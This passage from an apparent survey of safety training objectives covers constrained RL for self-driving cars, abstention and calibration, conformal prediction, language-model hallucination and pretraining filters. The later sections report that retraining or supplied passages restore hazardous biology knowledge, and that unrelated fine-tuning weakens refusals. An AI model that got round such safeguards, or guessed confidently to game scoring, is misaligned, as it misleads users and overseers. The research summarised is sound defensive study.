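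The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. Within that distance, it falls by one point per metre, so it is −0.4 at 60 cm from another vehicle and −1 on contact. The reward has no term for reaching the destination, because the policy learns that from the human drivers.

The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Lu and colleagues ranked the segments with a classifier that predicts whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss in a simulation of the same situation. All the methods they compared did best when trained on the most difficult 10% of segments:

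| | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Safety reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation plus safety reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

A failure is a segment in which the car hit something or left the road. In the hardest group, the combination failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation, or about 31 times instead of 51 in 1,200 segments. Over all segments, it covered less ground and failed slightly more often, though the difference in failures is within the variation between training runs. The safety reward helped in the situations it was meant for, but the results don't show that it made driving safer overall.

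The simulator also affects these numbers. Other road users replay their recorded movements and can't react, so a car that slows down more than the human did may be hit from behind. Lu and colleagues sorted 40 failures of each method by cause. Another road user ran into the car after it left the recorded path in 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of closed-loop imitation's. BC-SAC had 8 clipping collisions, against 16 for closed-loop imitation. But its reward does not directly penalise bad lane choice, and it had 7 collisions after moving into the wrong lane or merging badly, while closed-loop imitation had none.

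### Later driving systems

Several newer systems also start from an imitation policy and fine-tune it with a safety signal. *WorldRFT* (2025) uses a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. Lu and colleagues had found that this kind of all-or-nothing reward led to more failures than their graded one, presumably because it provides no signal until a collision occurs.

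A car can avoid most collisions by hardly moving. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) therefore rewards progress along the route only if there is no collision, and gives −1 if there is one. *CARE-Drive* (2026) tested a similar bonus for safe progress. The overall driving score was 88.74 without the bonus, rose to 88.84 with a weight of 1, and fell slightly below 88.74 with a weight of 2. A gain of 0.1 points is too small to show that the bonus matters.

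*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving network for safety as well as imitation, without RL. The network proposes many paths and predicts, for each path, the probability of avoiding each nearby road user at each moment. The training objective adds losses for these predictions to the imitation loss. The network multiplies the probabilities into a score that helps determine which path the car takes. On NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded scenes, the planned paths led to collisions in 61 of 12,146 scenes (0.5%). A simpler version without the safety scores had a rate of about 1.2%, which was already lower than the rates of the earlier systems compared. In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulation of 220 dangerous routes, the full system succeeded on only 42%. *SafeDrive* describes its scores as proxies, not formal guarantees.

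### A fixed fine or a fixed limit

Any reward that combines progress and collisions sets how much progress makes up for a collision. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), for example, fine-tunes a robot's navigation with a weight of −5 on the share of a planned path that runs through obstacles. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an announcement of a set of test environments, illustrates the difficulty using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision.

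Suppose such a car has three options, with one point per trip:

| | Trips per hour | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 12 | 0.03 |
| Drive carefully | 10 | 0.005 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 |

Driving fast scores highest if the penalty is below 80 points, and staying parked scores highest if it is above 2,000. Careful driving scores highest only when the penalty is between these values, and the developer has to guess a suitable penalty before knowing what the car will learn to do.

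In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) found that a much narrower range of penalty coefficients worked in practice. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle and penalised it for leaving a safe zone. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot ran well but incurred very large penalties for leaving the zone. With a coefficient of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

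The alternative is to choose the acceptable collision rate and let training find the fine. The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. It consists of the possible situations and actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, a reward, a separate cost and a limit $d$. The cost might be 1 for each collision and 0 otherwise. Training should then solve

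$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $J_c$ the expected total cost. A system can have several costs, each with its own limit, like aviation's maximum failure rates.

### The multiplier update

The usual way to solve this problem is to turn the limit into an adjustable fine $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

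Training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy with the current fine, then measures the cost and updates the fine with a step size $\alpha$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda + \alpha\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

With a limit of 0.01 collisions per hour, a measured rate of 0.03 and a step size of 10, the multiplier rises by $10 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.2$ per update. If the rate later drops to 0.005, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update.

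This update has two weaknesses in the car example above. The multiplier starts at 0 and must reach 80 before careful driving becomes the better choice. That takes 400 updates, during which the car has three times the permitted number of collisions. A larger step size would shorten this phase but make the multiplier swing more widely.

After that, the multiplier hovers around 80. Each update with fast driving raises it by 0.2, and four updates with careful driving bring it back down. The car drives fast a fifth of the time and averages exactly 0.01 collisions per hour. This is also the mathematically best solution, because the car completes 10.4 trips per hour instead of 10. The formulation doesn't reward staying below the limit, so the best policy uses the whole allowance whenever allowing more collisions increases the reward.

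### Constrained policy optimisation and Safety Gym

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the policy close to the limit throughout training. It calculates a new multiplier from scratch at every update:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes to the parameters would affect both.
3. Among the changes that keep the new policy similar to the old one and the predicted cost within the limit, choose the one with the highest predicted reward.
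4. If there is no such change, reduce the cost and ignore the reward.
5. Shrink the step if the recorded data suggest that it would still break the limit.

They proved that, if each update solves the problem in step 3 exactly, the expected cost afterwards is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\delta$ limits how much the policy may change in one update, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost that following the new policy for a single action can cause in any one situation. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the guarantee is very loose.

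In experiments, CPO kept the cost near the limit, which is much better than this bound guarantees. The ordinary multiplier update often overshot the limit. With the four-legged robot, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350, and then rose faster than the multiplier. For a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the reward.

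A larger comparison reversed the ranking. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested the methods on Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments. In each one, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Every time step with an unsafe contact costs 1, and the limit was an average of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. The results below are relative to PPO, a standard RL algorithm that ignores the cost:

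| | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO (another standard algorithm) | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The simple multiplier methods nearly met the limit, while CPO removed only about 40% of the excess. Ray and colleagues attributed this to approximation errors in CPO, which matter more in these harder environments. They also left out a learned predictor of failure that the original CPO had used, and they warned that their settings might not show any method at its best. The result is still credible, particularly since Achiam, a coauthor, had led the work on CPO.

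Meeting the limit reduced the multiplier methods' reward by two thirds or more. The reduction was largest for Doggo, a four-legged robot. Without constraints it learned to walk and complete its tasks, but with a multiplier its relative reward was 0.05 for TRPO and 0.00 for PPO. The penalties probably discouraged movement before the robot had learned to walk. Like the laser-scanner robot at its strictest safety level, Doggo came close to meeting its safety requirement but achieved almost nothing.

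Some newer benchmarks still build on Safety Gym. *GUARD* (2023), for example, extends it into a common platform for comparing safe RL algorithms. Recent work on self-driving cars mostly uses simulators such as Bench2Drive, nuPlan and AlpaSim.

### Safety critics

A cost limit applies to a whole policy, but a robot also needs to know whether its next action is dangerous. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a second network, called a safety critic, to estimate the probability that an action will lead to failure later. Their method, SQRL, trains the critic to satisfy

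$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure}\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next situation and action. Each failure thus raises the estimates for the actions that led up to it.

SQRL first has the robot practise an easier task in a setting where failures do no harm. When the robot then learns the real task, SQRL samples several possible actions and rejects any whose estimated failure probability exceeds a threshold. If it rejects them all, it uses the one with the lowest estimate.

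All three tests were simulations. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the robot fell in only 1% of the time while learning. With a threshold of 0.05 it took the long way round, and with 0.2 it risked crossing the bridge. A walking robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk at 0.4, roughly a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand learning to rotate a cube dropped it less often than with any other method, but was overly cautious and did the task worse than with ordinary RL.

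The discount $\gamma$ lowers the critic's estimate below the true probability of failure. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure 5 steps away gets a value of 0.59, but one 30 steps away gets 0.04, so a threshold of 0.05 would allow the action. If the action can't be undone, the estimate may rise above the threshold too late to prevent the failure.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that the method keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold, but only if the critic is exactly right, the practice data covers everything the robot meets later, and a safe action always exists. They also assumed that no action leads directly to failure with a non-zero probability below the threshold, so the proof doesn't cover the rare failures that matter most in a car or an aircraft.

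Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, use a related idea to repair an existing driving policy. They sort situations into three groups:

- The original policy will stay safe indefinitely, so they leave its actions alone.
- The original policy will eventually crash, but different actions could bring the car back to the first group. A second network corrects the actions until it gets there.
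- No available correction leads back to the first group.

The correction supplies the recovery actions that human recordings lack, without retraining the policy on situations it already handles. It reduced safety incidents by 48% in 1,708 closed-loop nuPlan scenarios. Guan and Li also offer a guarantee, but it assumes that the car's surroundings change predictably and that the groups are known exactly, whereas in practice neural networks estimate them.

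### What a cost limit leaves out

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters. In Safety Gym, a robot could avoid every hazard in 39 episodes and spend all 1,000 steps of the fortieth in contact with one. Its average cost would be exactly 25, which meets the limit. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, including a limit on the probability of a high total cost, a separate limit for every situation, and a limit on CVaR. In this example, the CVaR for the worst 2.5% of episodes would be 1,000. As with a weighted loss, the cost also has to reflect severity.

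Violations during learning are a separate problem. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without a memory of past experience or a model of their surroundings must keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), simulated cars collided 2.29 times per kilometre on average during fine-tuning with a reward based on time to collision. A better-informed reward reduced this to 0.96. Only safety filters that rely on a backup manoeuvre and override the policy when necessary prevented collisions in all 20 fine-tuning runs.

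*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) removed the collision penalty and rewarded the car based on a vision-language model's assessment of the scene. Its method had the lowest rate of extreme collisions among those compared without the penalty. But the cars still crashed in the simulator during training, so the result doesn't yet show that real cars could learn this way.

Finally, the cost may leave out a hazard. The planner in *AXE* (2026) learned by imitation and then by RL in a closed-loop simulator, but its training labels did not include the state of traffic lights, so it can drive through a red light. Some critics of constrained RL argue that it only moves the difficulty from designing a good reward to designing a good cost. Ray and colleagues reply with the conjecture that costs are easier to reuse, because "do not strike a person" applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling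 one product is of little use for another. Even if they are right, designers still have to identify the hazards, because a policy can meet every limit on its measured costs and still be dangerous because of a hazard nobody measured.

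## Training models to abstain and to report their uncertainty

The objectives described so far make a model respond to every input, however weak the evidence. A model could abstain when its confidence is low, so that a doctor reads the scan instead or a self-driving car slows down. Training a model to do this requires a score for abstaining as well as for right and wrong answers.

### When guessing pays

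Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and abstaining earns 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$, it earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. Answering therefore beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

For $c = 9$, the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds 0.9. For $c = 0$, it should always answer, because a wrong guess carries no penalty. A similar calculation determines when a car should brake.

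Plain accuracy is the case $c = 0$. As an example, take a diagnostic model that reads 100 scans. It has a 95% chance of being right on 80 of them and a 40% chance on the other 20:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score with $c = 9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 84 | 16 | 0 | 84% | −60 |
| Abstains on the 20 hard scans | 76 | 4 | 20 | 76% | 40 |

A developer who compares the two by accuracy will choose the one that makes four times as many wrong diagnoses.

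### Calibration

The threshold is useful only if the confidence figures are accurate. A model is calibrated if its answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 answers with 60% confidence, of which 55 are right. The gaps are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the average gap, called the expected calibration error, is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. With $c = 9$, answers with 90% confidence would break even if the model were calibrated, but here they lose an average of 1.5 points each.

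Abstention requires good ranking as well as calibration, meaning that right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. For example, a model that reports 75% confidence on every case and is right on 75% of them is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Cross-entropy encourages calibration, because its average is lowest when the output probabilities match the true frequencies. But a large network's scores can keep growing after it has fitted its training data, which pushes its confidence towards 100%. A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant, chosen using separate data. The National Academies note that such simple corrections need very little data. A car could update them while driving, because it can observe where other road users went a few seconds after predicting it. For complex outputs,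 such as the shape of a tumour, calibration is still ad hoc.

### Selective prediction and SelectiveNet

A selective model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. The simplest kind is an ordinary classifier that answers only when its highest output probability exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this probability the softmax response, after the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities. Raising the threshold reduces the share of cases answered and usually also the error rate among them. The risk–coverage curve plots this error rate (the risk) against the share of cases answered (the coverage).

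Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, made abstention part of training. Their network outputs a label $f(x)$ and a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1 that determines whether to answer. With a target share $k$, the main part of the objective is

$$\frac{\sum_i g(x_i)\,L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)}{\sum_i g(x_i)} + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\; k - \bar{g}\big)^2$$

The first term is the average loss on the answered cases. The second is a penalty that applies if $\bar{g}$, the average of $g$, falls below the target. Suppose four images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 3, the target is 75%, and $\lambda$ is 32, as in the experiments. Answering all four gives 0.9, and answering the first three gives 0.2. Answering only the first two lowers the average loss to 0.15 but adds a penalty of 2, so the total is 2.15, the highest of the three.

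Geifman and El-Yaniv compare training a model to abstain to an exam in which students answer any five of ten questions, so a student who studies only the five easiest topics may do best. This strategy is dangerous if the hard topics are the ones that matter for safety. A network trained this way from the start can also settle on the wrong subset of cases before it has learned useful features. SelectiveNet therefore has a third output, used only in training, that must label every image and contributes half of the total objective.

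On CIFAR-10, the benchmark of tiny photographs, the error rates among answered images were:

| Share answered | Ordinary network, softmax response | SelectiveNet |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% |

At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet would make about 69 errors on 8,000 answered images, compared with 84 for the ordinary network. Most of the reduction from the 6.79% error rate comes from abstaining itself, which needs no special training.

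The share of inputs that a model answers also has to be checked on new data. A SelectiveNet trained to answer 75% of images answered 80% of the test images. The ordinary network answered only 64% when its threshold was set on the training images, where networks are overconfident. Setting the threshold on separate images, which need no labels, largely corrects the share answered for both networks.

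### Do special objectives beat plain confidence?

Later comparisons cast doubt on SelectiveNet's advantage. *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction* (2020) measured how many images each method could classify at a fixed error rate. The softmax response classified more than SelectiveNet in five of six comparisons. With a target error of 1% on CIFAR-10, for example, the softmax response classified 67.2% of images, SelectiveNet 64.5%, and the paper's own method 74.0%.

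Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, ran a much broader test, though without SelectiveNet. They included ConfidNet, which trains an additional output to predict the probability that the classifier gives to the true label, and Deep Gamblers, which adds an "abstain" option to the loss. Their measure averages the error rate among answered cases over all possible thresholds. Some of the results for conventional image networks were:

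| | Softmax response | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 6.2% | 14.3% | 10.1% |
| Same, after a shift | 7.0% | 14.4% | 8.9% |
| Tissue images | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Same, after a shift | 14.3% | 13.2% | 21.8% |
| Everyday objects | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Same, after a shift | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

The special methods sometimes outperformed the softmax response, as on the familiar tissue images, but none did so across the whole range of conditions. Some variants of the softmax response, such as its average over 50 runs with random units switched off, performed better than the original.

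Earlier studies had often measured only how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones. On that measure, ConfidNet beats the averaged softmax response on CIFAR-10. But randomly switching off parts of the network during training also made the classifier more accurate, so the averaged softmax response scored slightly better on the combined measure. Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding had worsened the softmax response's results. Standard 32-bit precision rounds very high probabilities to exactly 1, which erases the differences between them. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, higher precision cut the average error from 0.35% to 0.10%.

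A special loss can still help by improving the classifier. Among conventional networks, those trained with the Deep Gamblers loss performed best on three of the six familiar test sets, but only when the averaged softmax response, rather than the method's own abstention score, determined which cases they answered. *Confidence-aware Contrastive Learning for Selective Classification* (2024) reports the same pattern for several methods with separate abstention outputs, and credits Feng and colleagues with observing it first. Networks trained with the paper's own method had the lowest error on CIFAR-100 when they answered at least half the images. On a larger benchmark, its classifier was about 1% more accurate even before any abstention, which may explain part of the gain on that benchmark.

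Other work does not change the training loss. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) save intermediate versions of a network during training and abstain when these still disagree with the final label late in training. They report state-of-the-art results. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (2024), which lets an unsure model give a broader label, found that pretraining on more images improved some models by up to 40%. A developer would probably do well to start with the best available classifier and its softmax response, and adopt a special objective only if it performs better on the application's own data.

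Abstention can also harm particular groups, as the title of *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) indicates. Suppose a detector is right on 60 of 100 night scenes, but 40 of those right answers have low confidence and only 10 of the 40 wrong ones do. Abstaining on low confidence leaves 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so accuracy at night falls from 60% to 40%, even if overall accuracy rises.

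### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction represents a classifier's uncertainty by giving a set of possible labels instead of one. The developer first runs the trained classifier on separate calibration examples and records the probability it assigns to each example's correct label. With 999 examples and a target of including the correct label 99% of the time, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these probabilities. For a new case, the set contains every label whose probability is at or above the threshold.

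The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the probability the classifier assigns to its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The set omits the correct label only if that probability is among the ten lowest, which happens 1% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, although a bad one produces large, uninformative sets.

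The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new case is equally likely. Distribution shift breaks this assumption, so the guarantee no longer applies. The 99% is also an average over all cases, so a disease that makes up 1% of cases could be missing from every set without violating the guarantee.

Stutz, Dvijotham and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Conformal Classifiers*, trained networks to produce smaller sets. Their method, conformal training, splits each batch in two. It computes a threshold $\tau$ from the first half and builds sets for the second half, then adjusts the network to lower

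$$\log\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(0,\;\sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{s_k-\tau}{T}\right) - 1\right)\right]$$

Here $s_k$ is the score of label $k$, and $\sigma$ turns its distance from the threshold into a number between 0 and 1. The sum is a smooth version of the set's size, so gradient descent can reduce it. A smaller $T$ makes the approximation more accurate. The penalty is close to zero for sets with one label. After training, the developer discards $\tau$ and calibrates again in the ordinary way, so the guarantee still holds.

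With a 99% target and an added term that rewards including the correct label, the average set for photographs of clothing shrank from 2.05 labels to 1.67. On CIFAR-10 it shrank only from 2.93 to 2.84, probably because Stutz and colleagues trained just a final layer on top of an existing network. When they trained whole networks from scratch, the single best label could be 2–6% less accurate.

The method can also penalise particular combinations of true label and label in the set, such as a very serious disease in the set for a patient with a mild one. In a test with 100 types of object, such a penalty cut the share of human-made objects whose sets included natural ones from 40% to 16%, but the average set grew from roughly 10.5 labels to 16.5. In medicine, the penalty might also exclude a serious disease from sets where it belongs, and the guarantee would not prevent this because it holds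 only on average.

### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) apply the scoring argument to chatbot hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

Their explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen, but it learns to give a date anyway because text that mentions birthdays usually does. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many similar facts are missing from it. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays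 wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

However, a finished system need not hallucinate, since a program could look up a fixed list of answers, use a calculator for sums and otherwise output "I don't know". The second part of the explanation is therefore the later training that turns the imitator into an assistant. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". This is the case $c = 0$, in which guessing is always the best policy. The tenth may give "I don't know" less credit than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

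They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, which is the earlier formula solved for $c$. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 (the paper prints 2) and 9 for 0.9. When the threshold is stated, the same model can do well at every threshold by changing how often it answers.

The argument about incentives is sound, but the paper does not train a model with the new scoring, so how much it would reduce hallucination is still unknown. The scoring also penalizes a wrong birthday and a wrong drug dose equally. Kalai and colleagues say the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks because harm depends on how the model is used. The developer of a medical assistant knows how it will be used and could set the penalty to reflect that harm.

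### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for language models often gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, which also rewards guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and changed the reward to

$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for weather and other forecasts. With a stated confidence of 0.6, a correct answer earns 0.84 and a wrong one −0.36.

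If an answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. The logarithmic loss would also encourage accurate confidence, but it can reward a deliberate error more than an honest answer. With that loss, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of −0.31, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, would receive 0.

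Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
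|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, plus a second model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward made the model's stated confidence far more accurate, with almost no drop in correct answers and no need for a second model. On unfamiliar kinds of question, however, stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would not be very reliable for them.

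The new reward's advantage in ranking right answers above wrong ones is less clear. On the training task, the model trained with it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 69% of the time. For confidence stated after ordinary training, the figure was 50%, the same as chance. But the probability that the ordinarily trained model assigned to the words of its answer did slightly better than the new reward, at 72%, which resembles the results for image classifiers. On the other sets, the new reward did better, with 68% against 60%.

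In a second experiment, on mathematics, the calibration error was 0.26 with the ordinary reward and 0.10 with the new one. Showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis beforehand improved calibration further but substantially reduced accuracy on other subjects. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the method as a drop-in replacement for the correctness reward but adds no experiments. Tests on larger models would show whether the improvement holds for the systems people use.

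### Safe fallbacks and unfamiliar inputs

So far, abstaining has cost nothing, which is rarely true in a physical system. If it costs $b$ points, answering is better when

$$p > \frac{c-b}{1+c}$$

With $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.9 if abstaining is free and 0.7 if it costs 2 points. If abstaining is as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is zero and the option is worthless. A radiology model can pass a scan to a doctor, provided that the doctor has time to read it. A car at 100 km/h travels 280 metres in the ten seconds that a distracted driver might need to take over, so it needs a fallback of its own, such as slowing down and pulling over. An autonomous program that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it in a worse state than either finishing or never starting. (Refusing a harmful request is a separate matter, since the model may know the answer perfectly well.)

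Abstaining can also cause more disruption when many cases become difficult at once. A hospital that plans for doctors to read the 10% of scans on which its model abstains may find that the model abstains on half of all scans after a new scanner is installed. Fog could make every self-driving car on a motorway pull over at the same time.

The opposite failure, high confidence in a wrong answer, is more dangerous because it triggers no fallback. Jaeger and colleagues found that the average error among answered cases rose from 0.8% to 17.5% when the everyday objects belonged to unfamiliar subtypes, and from 1.0% to 14.3% when the tissue images were shifted. The classifiers also made more errors overall after these shifts, so the increase does not reflect only less reliable confidence scores. Still, abstaining on low confidence failed to catch many of the additional errors.

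Entirely new kinds of object are a further problem because a classifier trained to recognize only apes and bears must divide 100% of its probability between them, even when the picture shows a house number. In tests by Jaeger and colleagues, methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs did best on such extreme cases, but the softmax response beat them on subtler changes, such as blurred images or new breeds of ape. No method was reliable for both. The National Academies say that developers must calibrate uncertainty for the conditions after deployment, which requires data from those conditions, and a system has no such data for a hazard it meets for the first time.

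## Safety objectives in the training of language models

Developers want a language model to refuse some requests even when it could answer them, to be honest about what it has done, and to still answer the harmless questions that make up most of its use. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, does not optimize for any of these aims.

### Next-token prediction

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it reads a huge collection of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it, by minimising

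$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_j \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

Language model pretraining is empirical risk minimisation (ERM) with cross-entropy, in which every token has the same weight, whether it appears in a racist insult or a chemistry textbook.

Suppose 30% of the replies in heated forum threads are insults. A model that gives insults a probability of 30% has an average loss of 0.88 bits on the choice between an insult and a civil reply, while a politer model that gives them 3% has a loss of 1.55 bits. Standard training minimises this loss, so it pushes the model towards the forum's own rate of insults. The same holds for falsehoods, private addresses and bad code. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* that a model given low-quality code to continue will probably write more of it, even if the user wanted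 good code.

Developers can change the pretraining text or loss, train the pretrained model further on human preferences or written rules, or adjust its internal activity while it runs. Each of these methods can make the model less useful, an effect often called a safety tax.

### Filtering and labelling the pretraining text

Korbak and colleagues compared five ways of using a quality score during pretraining. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on 3.3 billion tokens, and an automatic scorer rated each sentence or line. Separate experiments used scores for offensive language, personal information and breaches of a Python style guide.

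Filtering drops the documents with the worst average scores. Conditional training keeps every document but puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence. When someone uses the trained model, the software starts the output with the "good" marker. A third method multiplies the log-probability of each sentence by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the sentence's score and $\beta$ is a constant. This method closely resembles the harm-weighted losses for pedestrians.

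Conditional training had the best results overall. It cut the average offensiveness score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and roughly matched standard training on language-understanding tests. On a programming test, every method except filtering scored lower than standard training. Filtering reduced unwanted output nearly as much as conditional training, and slightly more for code style, but caused the largest loss of general ability in two of the three experiments. The weighted loss reduced unwanted output only a little and made the models noticeably worse.

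Introducing the labels earlier also helped reduce leaks of personal information. The leakage score was 0.0013 with labels throughout pretraining, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

These scores come from the same automatic scorers that labelled the training data, so they don't capture harm that the scorers miss. An automated adversary also kept finding prompts that drew worse output through all ten rounds, although the models with conditional training resisted it much better than the standard ones.

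### Removing facts and removing tendencies

Two larger studies from 2025 seem to disagree about filtering. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, wanted models that lack certain knowledge about dangerous biology, and that would still lack it after someone had downloaded and retrained them. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A cheap first filter flagged every document with at least two terms from a list. A small classifier could then rescue the harmless ones. The first two filtered models below differ in whether that classifier worked in the last stage of pretraining, which concentrates on high-quality text:

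| | No filter | Word list only | Word list, then classifier in last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents removed, main stage | 0% | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Documents removed, last stage | 0% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored singly | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The filter took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the model's general ability barely changed. But the word list alone must have removed a lot of harmless scientific text, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may affect the model in ways that standard tests miss.

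The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the removed subject, more than ten times as many as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. But they still answered questions about it well when given a passage containing the answer. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity on a hazardous topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining combined with supplied passages.

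Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found that filtering alone made things worse. They rated web text for harmfulness and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures. All the models then learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and at that point they all looked safe. Maini and colleagues next fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which has nothing to do with safety, and measured how often harmful requests succeeded:

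| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average of nine general tests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text rated fully safe | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten versions of unsafe text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus examples of refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

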